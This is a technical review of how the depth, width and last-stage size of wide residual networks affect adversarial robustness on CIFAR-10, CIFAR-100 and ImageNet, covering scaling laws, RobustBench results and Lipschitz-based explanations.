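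That gain of 0.39 points between two individual networks could be chance, because ten runs of WRN-28-10 without added images had a spread of 0.39 points with ordinary cropping and 0.24 with CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues did not report a WRN-70-20, which would have almost the same number of parameters as WRN-106-16. Comparing the two would have shown whether the extra capacity helped more as width.

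Their smaller networks allow a rough comparison of depth and width. Without added images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-10 added about 10 million parameters and raised robust accuracy by 0.69 points with ordinary cropping and 0.59 with CutMix. Doubling the width of the 34-layer network then added about 139 million parameters and raised robust accuracy by a further 0.56 and 1.16 points, respectively. The extra layers gave a larger gain per parameter, as in the 2020 grid, but they were again the smaller addition, and their gain is close to the noise.

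### The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training images. Using a recipe close to that of Wang and colleagues, they trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters. Three had a width factor of 4 (28, 40 and 82 layers), three had a width factor of 12 (28, 58 and 82 layers), and two had a width factor of 16 (70 and 82 layers).

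The training images came from three generators under seven settings. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. Their data sets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54 and contained 5 million to 100 million images. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image once.

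They then fitted three formulas to the results. With the published constants filled in, the second of these is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under attack, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third is the minimum loss that remains however large both become, and it is higher when the training images are less realistic. The fit used images from four of the generator settings and accurately predicted the losses on two others.

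The formula does not include depth or width, so it treats any two networks with the same number of parameters as equivalent. Bartoldson and colleagues varied both dimensions, and some of their eight networks differ in only one. But no two have the same number of parameters, so the study does not compare a deep, narrow network with a shallow, wide one of equal size. The formula's close fit suggests that shape had no very large effect over this range, though a moderate effect could still be hidden in the constants for $N$.

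The compute estimate makes the same simplification. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step uses as much computation as 27 forward passes, and they approximate total training compute as $7822\,ND$ operations. This approximation was accurate to within 1% for all their runs, but it relies on uniform stages and would fail for a network with a narrowed last stage. The law therefore can't be used directly to decide where in a network to put capacity.

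### Compute-optimal size and WRN-82-8

Under the formula above, the network size that minimizes the loss for a given training budget grows as the 0.48 power of the budget, and the number of images as the 0.52 power, so a designer with more computation should increase both at about the same rate. A simpler fit to the best runs at each budget gave 0.56 and 0.43. With the least realistic images, the same method gave 0.73 and 0.27, which favours using extra computation for a larger network over adding more of these images.

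The near-equal split may be specific to adversarially trained networks of one family. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that a tenfold increase in data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by about 13.4%. However, that study compares models with different architectures and training objectives, and uses attacks without access to the network's gradients, so its rates do not estimate the same quantities.

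All three formulas in the CIFAR-10 study imply that Wang and colleagues' record WRN-70-16 was too large for the amount of data it processed. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters can process about 3.4 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained such a network, WRN-82-8, which reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.90 points above the WRN-70-16.

The trade of parameters for images explains part of the gain. For these two networks at equal image quality, the formula predicts a loss about 0.005 lower for WRN-82-8, which corresponds to about 0.4 points of robust accuracy. The remaining half point could come from a better mix of generated images, from the deeper, narrower shape or from chance. Wang and colleagues used one generator and repeated its images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues combined several generators. A WRN-34-13 would have almost the same number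 of parameters as WRN-82-8, so training it on the same images would isolate the effect of shape.

The prediction for WRN-82-8 was also something of an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues left small networks trained on large, realistic data sets out of the main fit, because the smallest ones had higher losses than the formula allowed. WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, falls below their cutoff of 100 million. Including the excluded runs changed the constants only slightly, and the result supported the prediction that a smaller network could do better. The best size is not sharply defined, since halving it raises the computation needed for the same loss by only about 10%.

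With a larger budget, the same approach led to WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million images, and it reached 73.71%. It had both more parameters and more training data than WRN-82-8, so its advantage over that model is not evidence about shape either.

The formula also suggests that networks in this family could reach at most about 90% robust accuracy, at a loss of 0.48, even with unlimited parameters and perfectly realistic images. With images as realistic as the best in the study, the limit would be about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data.

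Some of the shortfall may come from the test images themselves. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 got wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from their labels that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Assuming people would label every image outside those 2,629 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The study was small and its human labellers knew the data set well, but it suggests that even a perfect architecture would score below 100%.

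Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard WRN-28-10, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of natural images of a class had about 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks were far from the human range.

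### What the RobustBench ranking can show

In April 2026, WRN-94-16 still led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench. The second entry was the same network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack designed to get around MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%. WRN-82-8 came third, a modified WRN-70-16 by Peng and colleagues came fourth with 71.07%, and the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues came fifth. The highest-ranked 28-layer network was a WRN-28-10, in ninth place with 67.73%.

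*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, rather than using the diffusion model only as a source of images. This improved adversarial training on several data sets. If the method produces a new record, the result will again reflect both the architecture and a new training recipe.

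Deep, wide networks can reach high scores in the ranking, but the entries differ in too many other ways to attribute those scores to the networks' shape. The eight entries that share an unmodified WRN-70-16 layout range from 57.20% to 70.69%. All seven WRN-34-20 entries score below 59%, but none of them was trained with added images, whereas six of the eight WRN-70-16 networks were, so the lower scores don't establish that 34 layers are too few.

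The order even reverses among ranked entries without added images, where the best WRN-34-20 has 58.09% and the best WRN-70-16 has 57.61%. This doesn't show that the shallower network is better, since the recipes still differ. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% with a WRN-70-16 and no added images, but the ranking omits this result.

Researchers have tested a limited range of shapes, partly out of habit and partly because of the compute required. Wang and colleagues used WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 because these were the most common architectures on RobustBench, and their results strengthened WRN-70-16's position as a reference point for later work. They also found that adversarial training took too much compute to repeat every experiment and estimate the variation between runs. Comparing another shape fairly with a record network requires an equally long training run, and so about as much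 compute. WRN-46-15, the better network of the matched pair in the 2020 grid, doesn't appear in the ranking.

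## Shrinking the last stage of WideResNet-34

WRN-70-16 and nearly all the other networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking use the same number of blocks and the same width factor in each of their three stages, which puts about three-quarters of the weights in the last stage. In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the stages of WRN-34-10 separately and found that a smaller last stage often made the network more robust.

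### The grid of 125 depth settings

Huang, Wang and colleagues gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and kept the width factor at 10, which produced 125 networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Training lasted 100 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. They then ranked the networks by accuracy under PGD-20 on the 10,000 test images.

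Networks with more parameters were not reliably more robust. Some with over 80 million parameters scored lower than others with 20 million, and scores among networks of about 20 million differed by about six percentage points. The table lists the five best networks and the standard one. Each name gives the number of blocks in stages 1, 2 and 3, and the FLOPs are derived from the layouts.

| Blocks per stage | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
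|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.19 | 7.6 | 86.84 | 54.03 |
| 9-9-1 | 25.88 | 8.5 | 86.90 | 53.65 |
| 7-9-3 | 39.71 | 8.5 | 86.91 | 53.16 |
| 7-7-1 | 21.27 | 6.7 | 87.01 | 52.97 |
| 7-5-1 | 17.58 | 5.7 | 86.82 | 52.93 |
| 5-5-5 (WRN-34-10) | 46.16 | 6.7 | 87.06 | 51.43 |

All five have only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best, 9-7-1, has less than half the parameters of WRN-34-10, which ranks 45th of the 125.

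The fourth network, 7-7-1, gives the cleanest comparison because it differs from WRN-34-10 only in where the blocks are. Both networks have 15 blocks, and a block at width factor 10 needs about the same computation in any stage, so their total depth and FLOPs match. Moving four blocks out of the last stage raised robust accuracy by 1.54 points and removed 54% of the parameters.

The pattern extends beyond the top five. Of the ten networks that scored at least 52.5%, eight have a single block in the last stage, compared with only a fifth of the grid. One of the eight, 5-5-1, is WRN-34-10 with four blocks removed from the last stage. The two exceptions are 7-9-3 and 9-9-5. The 9-9-5 network keeps WRN-34-10's five-block last stage but has four more blocks in each earlier stage. Shrinking the last stage and deepening the earlier ones can therefore each help on their own.

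However, a short last stage is not enough to make a network robust. The networks at or below 50% all have a single block in stage 1 or stage 2, and some, such as 3-1-1 and 5-1-1, also have a single block in the last stage.

Huang, Wang and colleagues report one score per network in the grid, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. But two layouts appear twice in their paper with different scores. WRN-34-10 scores 51.43% in the depth experiments and 52.04% in the width experiments, and a network with a narrowed last stage scores 54.28% in one table and 54.99% in another. These gaps suggest that single runs vary by about half a point.

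With that much noise, the best of 125 equally good networks would score about 1.3 points above their average by luck alone. Part of 9-7-1's 2.60-point lead over the standard network is therefore probably luck, and the order within the top five means little. The short last stage shared by the top networks is better evidence than any one of their scores, because chance would rarely put so many networks of this kind at the top.

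### Changing one stage at a time

In a second experiment, Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the depth of one stage from nine blocks to one and kept five blocks in each of the others. Removing blocks from stage 1 or stage 2 lowered robust accuracy throughout, while removing them from the last stage raised it. They concluded that extra parameters help only in the earlier stages.

Changes in width had a similar effect. Narrowing stage 1 or stage 2 from a width factor of 10 to 4 reduced robust accuracy, and going on to 2 made little further difference. In the last stage, narrowing helped until the width factor reached 4:

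| Width factors | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.16 | 6.7 | 87.13 | 52.04 |
| 10-10-8 | 33.80 | 5.9 | 87.17 | 52.62 |
| 10-10-6 | 24.10 | 5.2 | 86.80 | 53.57 |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 4.8 | 87.03 | 54.28 |
| 10-10-2 | 12.66 | 4.5 | 86.79 | 53.95 |

Noise could explain the difference between any two neighbouring rows, except perhaps that between width factors of 8 and 6. But robust accuracy rises with each of the first three reductions in width, by 2.24 points in total, while clean accuracy barely changes. The difference between width factors of 4 and 2 is too small to show which is better.

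The 10-10-4 network has fewer parameters than WRN-34-10 and needs fewer FLOPs, so its advantage holds by either measure of size. Its robust accuracy is similar to that of 9-7-1, the best network in the depth grid, but 10-10-4 has 23% fewer parameters and needs 37% fewer FLOPs. Narrowing the last stage therefore looks like a more efficient way to get the benefit than rearranging the blocks.

Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower Lipschitz constant, a measure of how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes.

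### Combined cuts and scaling

The last stage still contributes to robustness, since robust accuracy fell two points below that of WRN-34-10 when Huang, Wang and colleagues removed it entirely. When they kept a single block there and also cut its width factor to 2, the network matched WRN-34-10 at about 52% with only about a quarter of the parameters. However, combining the two cuts lost the gain that each had brought separately.

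Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried all 25 combinations of the five best depth settings with the five width settings in the table above. None was more robust than 10-10-4 with its original five blocks per stage. Many reached about the same 54% but needed more computation. For example, they say that 7-9-3 blocks with 10-10-4 widths need twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10. Calculating from the layout gives a smaller figure, about 7.5 billion, which is 12% more than WRN-34-10 and 56% more than the plain 10-10-4 network. They did not try fractional width factors, and they acknowledge that a finer search might find a better network.

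Next, they multiplied all three width factors of the 10-10-4 network by the same number, to see whether the shape works at other sizes.

| Multiplier | Width factors | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 | 0.3 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27 | 1.2 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 1.0 | 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 4.8 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
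| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33 | 10.8 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 2.0 | 20-20-8 | 68.12 | 19.1 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The half-width network has less than a tenth of the parameters of WRN-34-10. It scores at least two points higher under PGD-20, but its clean accuracy is almost three points lower.

Robust accuracy levels off at the other end of the table, where going from a multiplier of 1 to 2 quadruples the parameters and adds 0.36 points. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two scores for the 10-10-4 network. Ordinary adversarial training may be part of the reason, since Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a heavier penalty on the damage an attack does.

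Huang, Wang and colleagues chose the largest network, with width factors of 20, 20 and 8, for their main tests and named it WRN-34-R. It scored 0.02 points higher than the 15-15-6 network, a difference of two test images, with nearly 80% more parameters and FLOPs. Choosing this network made the later comparisons harder to interpret.

### WRN-34-R against WRN-34-12

Huang, Wang and colleagues widened WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-12 (66.5 million parameters) to get a uniform network about the size of WRN-34-R (68.1 million). They trained both networks with four methods: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, MART and robust self-training (RST). MART is a loss that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong even without an attack. RST adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They repeated the first three methods on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100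 classes.

This time they used AutoAttack as well as PGD-20. They tested both the last checkpoint and the one with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. The table gives the AutoAttack results.

| Data set | Training | WRN-34-12, best checkpoint (%) | WRN-34-R, best checkpoint (%) | Gain at best checkpoint (points) | Gain at last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 49.18 | 50.03 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
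| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.83 | 53.46 | 1.63 | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 51.21 | 52.48 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | RST | 60.96 | 61.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 24.42 | 25.20 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.85 | 25.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 26.92 | 28.63 | 1.71 | 2.27 |

WRN-34-R was more robust in all seven pairs, at both checkpoints. Seven gains in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, though any single one could be partly due to it. Huang, Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as a consistent one to three points. Under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, it averages about one point, and four of the seven gains are smaller than that.

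The choice of attack matters most for ordinary adversarial training, the method used for the depth grid and the width tests. With this method, WRN-34-R led on CIFAR-10 by 2.26 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.85 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, its lead was almost the same under both attacks, at 1.65 and 1.63 points.

The earlier experiments used only PGD-20, so they probably overstate how much a smaller last stage helps. If the 2.24-point gain of the 10-10-4 network shrank in the same proportion, about 0.8 points would remain under AutoAttack. That would still be a good result for a network with 63% fewer parameters.

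The selection procedure may have added to the overstatement. Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD-20 accuracy on the test images to choose both the layout and the best checkpoint of each network. The AutoAttack comparison is partly protected because it uses a different attack and mostly different losses, but it uses the same CIFAR-10 test images.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested the networks with perturbations made for a ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples. These transferred attacks are weak, and all the adversarially trained networks kept almost all of their clean accuracy. Under transferred PGD-20, WRN-34-R led by 0.95 points with ordinary adversarial training, 0.43 with TRADES and 0.85 with MART. Its leads in clean accuracy were 0.95, 0.69 and 0.81 points, respectively. Better accuracy on unaltered images can therefore account for the result, so the test adds little evidence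 about robustness.

Adding weight averaging to the RST recipe raised WRN-34-R's accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.56% to 62.54%, a larger gain than the 0.60 points from changing the network's shape under the same recipe. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 62.80% with a uniform WRN-28-10 and the same number of extra images, but with a different recipe and selection of images, so the better layout did not make up for the difference in training.

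### Matching FLOPs as well as parameters

WRN-34-R has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12 but needs twice the FLOPs, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation.

A separate team, Huang, Lu and colleagues, provides the data to check this. They trained WRN-34-R and a range of uniform networks with TRADES, using almost the same schedule as the 2021 study, and averaged the results over three random seeds. One uniform network, WRN-46-14, has nearly the same FLOPs as WRN-34-R.

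| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97 ± 0.09 | 25.47 ± 0.10 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23 ± 0.07 | 26.31 ± 0.03 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 ± 0.18 | 26.28 ± 0.03 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80 ± 0.14 | 26.12 ± 0.24 |

The first two rows replicate the 2021 result. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R leads WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points, which is far larger than the variation between seeds. The lead in the original paper was 1.63 points.

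WRN-34-R's lead falls to 0.60 points against WRN-46-14, a uniform network with the same computation. This is about half of the original gain and more than three times the larger of the two spreads. WRN-34-R has just over half the parameters of WRN-46-14. It also beats WRN-70-16 by 0.43 points, with half the FLOPs and a quarter of the parameters.

On CIFAR-100, the lead of WRN-34-R nearly disappears, falling from 0.84 points over WRN-34-12 to 0.03 over WRN-46-14. Under PGD-20, however, WRN-34-R still leads WRN-46-14 by 1.14 points. It also has fewer parameters, and its clean accuracy is two points higher.

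WRN-46-14 differs from WRN-34-R in total depth as well as in how it divides capacity among the stages. In the 2020 grid, extra depth seemed to help more than extra width without added images, so part of the uniform network's score may come from its 12 extra layers. Neither team reported results for a WRN-34-17, which would match WRN-34-R in both depth and FLOPs (about 19 billion) and would isolate the effect of the narrow last stage.

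The smaller networks from the 2021 study can also be compared, but only under PGD-20. With ordinary adversarial training, WRN-34-12 scored 53.09% at its best checkpoint. The 15-15-6 network scored 55.33% with 12% more FLOPs and 42% fewer parameters. The 10-10-4 network beat WRN-34-12 by at least 1.19 points with half the FLOPs. Extra computation can't explain these leads, but they would probably be smaller under AutoAttack, as they were for WRN-34-R.

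The FLOP comparison weakens the case for WRN-34-R more than the case for shrinking the last stage. The uneven shape helps on both data sets when memory for weights is limited, but when computation is limited, it gains about half a point on CIFAR-10 and nothing measurable on CIFAR-100, at least at this size and with TRADES.

Huang, Lu and colleagues criticised the earlier work by Huang, Wang and colleagues for comparing its scaling rule with standard networks at only one size, about 68 million parameters, and for finding no rule for changing depth and width together. Huang, Lu and colleagues then searched for such a rule, and they also favoured a smaller last stage, with blocks in the proportions 2:2:1.

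### Other architectures

Huang, Wang and colleagues applied the width cut to three networks that are not wide residual networks: VGG-11, a stack of convolutions without shortcuts; DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group; and a network found by DARTS, an automatic architecture search method. They reduced the last stage of each to 40% of its width, for example from 512 to 205 channels in VGG-11, and did not widen the rest of the network to compensate.

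The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training. GAMA is a 100-step gradient attack that was stronger than PGD-20 on all these networks.

| Network | Parameters, before and after (millions) | PGD-20, before and after (%) | GAMA, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23, 5.83 | 45.46, 45.97 | 40.65, 41.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96, 6.00 | 54.79, 55.16 | 51.00, 51.44 |
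| DARTS | 6.58, 2.53 | 54.23, 55.01 | 50.74, 50.94 |

The gains are all below one point and come from single networks, so they are weak evidence that the cut improves robustness, but better evidence that it does no harm. Even that is useful, because the cut removed more than 60% of the DARTS network's parameters. At the last checkpoint, the gains under GAMA were larger, from 0.77 points for DenseNet-121 to 2.19 for DARTS. The smaller DARTS network lost less accuracy to robust overfitting between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

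AutoAttack results are usable only for VGG-11, which improved from 39.84% to 40.65%. The published paper lists identical AutoAttack scores for the reduced DenseNet and the reduced DARTS network, 47.75% at the last checkpoint and 50.54% at the best. Their scores under another attack, CW, also match, both before and after the reduction. Two such different networks are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place so many times, so at least some of the entries are probably copying errors. The paper does not show which are correct.

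*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-18 models at equal FLOPs. It cites the last-stage finding as evidence that the number of parameters alone does not determine robustness. Its method starts adversarial training with each of the network's eight blocks at a quarter of its usual internal width, then widens one block at a time during training. It chooses which block to widen using a score, which is the estimated number of independent directions in which the block's outputs vary under attack, divided by the block's internal width.

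The resulting network had almost exactly the same FLOPs as a standard ResNet-18 but 25% fewer parameters. Late blocks in ResNet-18 have the most parameters per FLOP, so the procedure must have shifted capacity towards earlier blocks. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 53.28% under PGD-20, compared with 51.70% for the standard ResNet-18.

The shape can't explain all of this gain, because growing a network gradually also changes how it is trained. Ye and colleagues ran a control with an extra loss term that stabilizes training. With that term, a fixed ResNet-18 reached 56.05%, a network that grew block by block in a set order into an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 56.52%, and one that grew unevenly according to the score reached 56.94% with 21% fewer parameters. The difference between the two grown networks is only 0.42 points and reflects the order of growth as well as the final shape. Ye and colleagues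 report no AutoAttack results.

The original study includes one test on ImageNet, in which Huang, Wang and colleagues cut the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% of its width and then widened the whole network to restore the original number of parameters. They used a fast form of adversarial training based on a one-step attack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 30.48% to 31.14%, and clean accuracy from 55.45% to 56.63%.

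This gain of 0.66 points has the same weakness as the comparison between WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12. If the cut applied to every convolution in the last stage, the altered ResNet-50 would need roughly 75% more FLOPs than the original, judging by its layout. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack, and Huang, Wang and colleagues report only one score for each network. The test is therefore only weak evidence of a benefit on ImageNet. *RobArch* (2023) gave more direct evidence by varying the number of blocks in four-stage ImageNet networks, and its best layout has a single block in the last stage.

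## Explanations for why a smaller last stage helps

Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that extra layers and channels help a network fit difficult images but also raise its Lipschitz constant, making its output more sensitive to changes in the input, and that a smaller last stage balances the two effects better. Other research suggests different causes, including overfitting in the late layers and a greater need for computation in the early ones.

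### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is small, a small perturbation cannot move the output far. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) supports the link with robustness by comparing two small networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their Lipschitz constants had upper bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually as the attack grew stronger. But those bounds differ five-hundredfold, so the comparison is a poor guide to small differences between adversarially trained networks.

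Nobody can compute the exact constant for a large network, but an upper bound is available. Each layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU adds no stretching, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on $L$. If the weights of layer $j$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected value satisfies

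$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where $h_j$ is the number of units in layer $j$.

In a two-layer network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units, 16 outputs and $\sigma$ = 0.1 in both layers, the layers contribute factors of (8 + 8) × 0.1 = 1.6 and (8 + 4) × 0.1 = 1.2, so the bound is 1.92. Widening the hidden layer to 256 units raises the factors to 2.4 and 2.0, and the bound to 4.8. Adding another hidden layer of 64 units to the original network multiplies its bound by 1.6, to about 3.1.

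These increases depend on the size of the weights. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, the added layer has a factor of 0.8, which lowers the bound. In a residual network, the shortcut adds one to each block's factor, so extra blocks always raise the bound. Extra width raises it only if $\sigma$ doesn't shrink to compensate. Common initialization methods make $\sigma$ inversely proportional to the square root of a layer's width, which cancels the effect of width at the start of training.

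Trained weights also need not be independent. Huang, Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of weights in three blocks of a trained WRN-34-10 to support the Gaussian assumption, but the shape of a distribution doesn't show whether the weights are independent. Dependence can make the spectral norm much larger. It is about 51$\sigma$ for a 640×640 matrix of independent weights, but 640$\sigma$ for one in which every weight equals $\sigma$.

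The bound can even rise while the true constant stays the same. In a WRN, batch normalization follows the first convolution of each block and rescales every channel to a standard spread. Doubling that convolution's weights doubles its factor in the bound, but the normalization cancels the change.

The measured effect of width on the Lipschitz constant of trained networks varies between studies. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks had larger local Lipschitz constants, in line with the bound. In the small networks of *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), the constant rose with depth but fell with width. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that an upper bound and a lower estimate of the constant both peak near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, then fall in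 larger networks. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023).

### The bound for convolutions

Huang, Wang and colleagues give a separate formula for convolutions, in which each layer contributes a factor of

$$\big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}} + (m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the side length of the grid, $k_j$ is the side length of the filter and $W_j$ is the number of channels. In WRN-34-10, the expression is about 784$\sigma$ for a layer in stage 1 and 354$\sigma$ for a layer in the last stage. If $\sigma$ is the same for every layer, removing blocks from stage 1 would therefore lower the bound most, but doing so reduced robustness in their experiments.

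The dependence on grid size appears to be a mistake. The derivation writes the convolution as a large matrix and treats its entries as independent, but most of them are zero and the rest repeat the same few weights. *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) derives a factor of about $k_j(\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+\sqrt{W_j})\,\sigma_j$, which hardly depends on the grid. An exact calculation in *Fantastic Four* (2019) shows why the grid has so little effect. The stretching factors of a convolution are those of a set of smaller matrices, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. A larger grid adds more matrices but doesn't make them bigger.

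The corrected factors are about 76$\sigma$ in stage 1 and 152$\sigma$ in the last stage, which favours removing blocks from the last stage if $\sigma$ is the same everywhere. But the correction doesn't explain the width results. Cutting a stage's width factor from 10 to 4 multiplies nearly every layer's factor in that stage by $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63, so the bound falls by roughly the same proportion whichever stage is narrowed.

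### Stability measurements by stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of their trained networks in two ways. Perturbation stability, a measure from Wu and colleagues, is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed perturbation, whether or not the label is correct. The empirical Lipschitz constant is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

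where $x_i'$ is an allowed alteration of test image $x_i$. They used PGD-20 to find the altered images, and calculated the value for the output of each block as well as for the whole network. The table shows what happened when they narrowed one part of the network.

| Narrowed part | Empirical Lipschitz constant, that stage | Empirical Lipschitz constant, whole network | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
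|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Lower | Not lower | Lower | Lower |
| Stage 2 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Last stage | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Huang, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage has more influence on the whole network's value because it is closer to the output, though they acknowledge that their theory covers only adjacent layers. Their comparison of WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12 fits this idea, since WRN-34-R had higher values in its two wide early stages but a lower value overall.

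The results for stage 2 show that a lower empirical Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a network more robust. Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to a trade-off with capacity. Clean accuracy supports this, because it fell when they narrowed stage 2 and barely changed when they narrowed the last stage. But the explanation then depends on the last stage having spare capacity, which the Lipschitz constant doesn't measure.

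The empirical constant also depends on the scale of the outputs. Halving every output halves the constant without changing any decision, so a lower value may only mean that the network is less confident. When blocks are compared, the number of output values matters too, because the numerator adds up the changes in all of them. The last-stage blocks of WRN-34-R have a third fewer output values than those of WRN-34-12, which alone could lower the constant.

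Perturbation stability doesn't depend on scale, but using it to explain the gain in robust accuracy nearly restates the gain. An image counts towards robust accuracy if its predicted label is both correct and stable. When clean accuracy barely changes, as with the 10-10-4 network, a rise in robust accuracy has to come from more stable labels.

### Robust overfitting in the late layers

Since the last stage holds most of a standard WRN's weights, it may be where the network most easily memorizes its training images. If so, a smaller last stage could help by reducing robust overfitting.

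Several studies trace robust overfitting to the late layers. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (*On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2024) divided networks into groups of layers and found that the problem came mostly from training the later ones. When they trained the early layers as usual and regularized the later ones, robust overfitting disappeared and robust accuracy rose.

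Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion using a four-stage, 18-layer residual network. During adversarial training, they reset half of the weights in one stage to random values. Resets in the early stages tended to lower robust test accuracy and left a large gap between training and test accuracy, while resets in the last two stages narrowed the gap.

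They then developed a method that resets 3.5% of the weights in the last two stages every five epochs. It also uses weight averaging and an extra loss term that keeps predictions close to those of the averaged network. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, this method reached 51.37% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 51.28% at its last, compared with 49.92% and 43.82% for weight averaging alone. Restraining the late layers may raise the best accuracy as well as prevent the later decline, although the extra loss term could account for some of the difference.

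In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, then reset chosen stages and trained only those adversarially. Robust overfitting was weaker when they trained stage 1, stage 2, or both, but robust accuracy was also lower. Training stages 2 and 3 together gave competitive, fairly stable accuracy. The last stage stayed frozen in all four cases, which fits the overfitting explanation. But that stage holds about 75% of a ResNet-18's weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its size.

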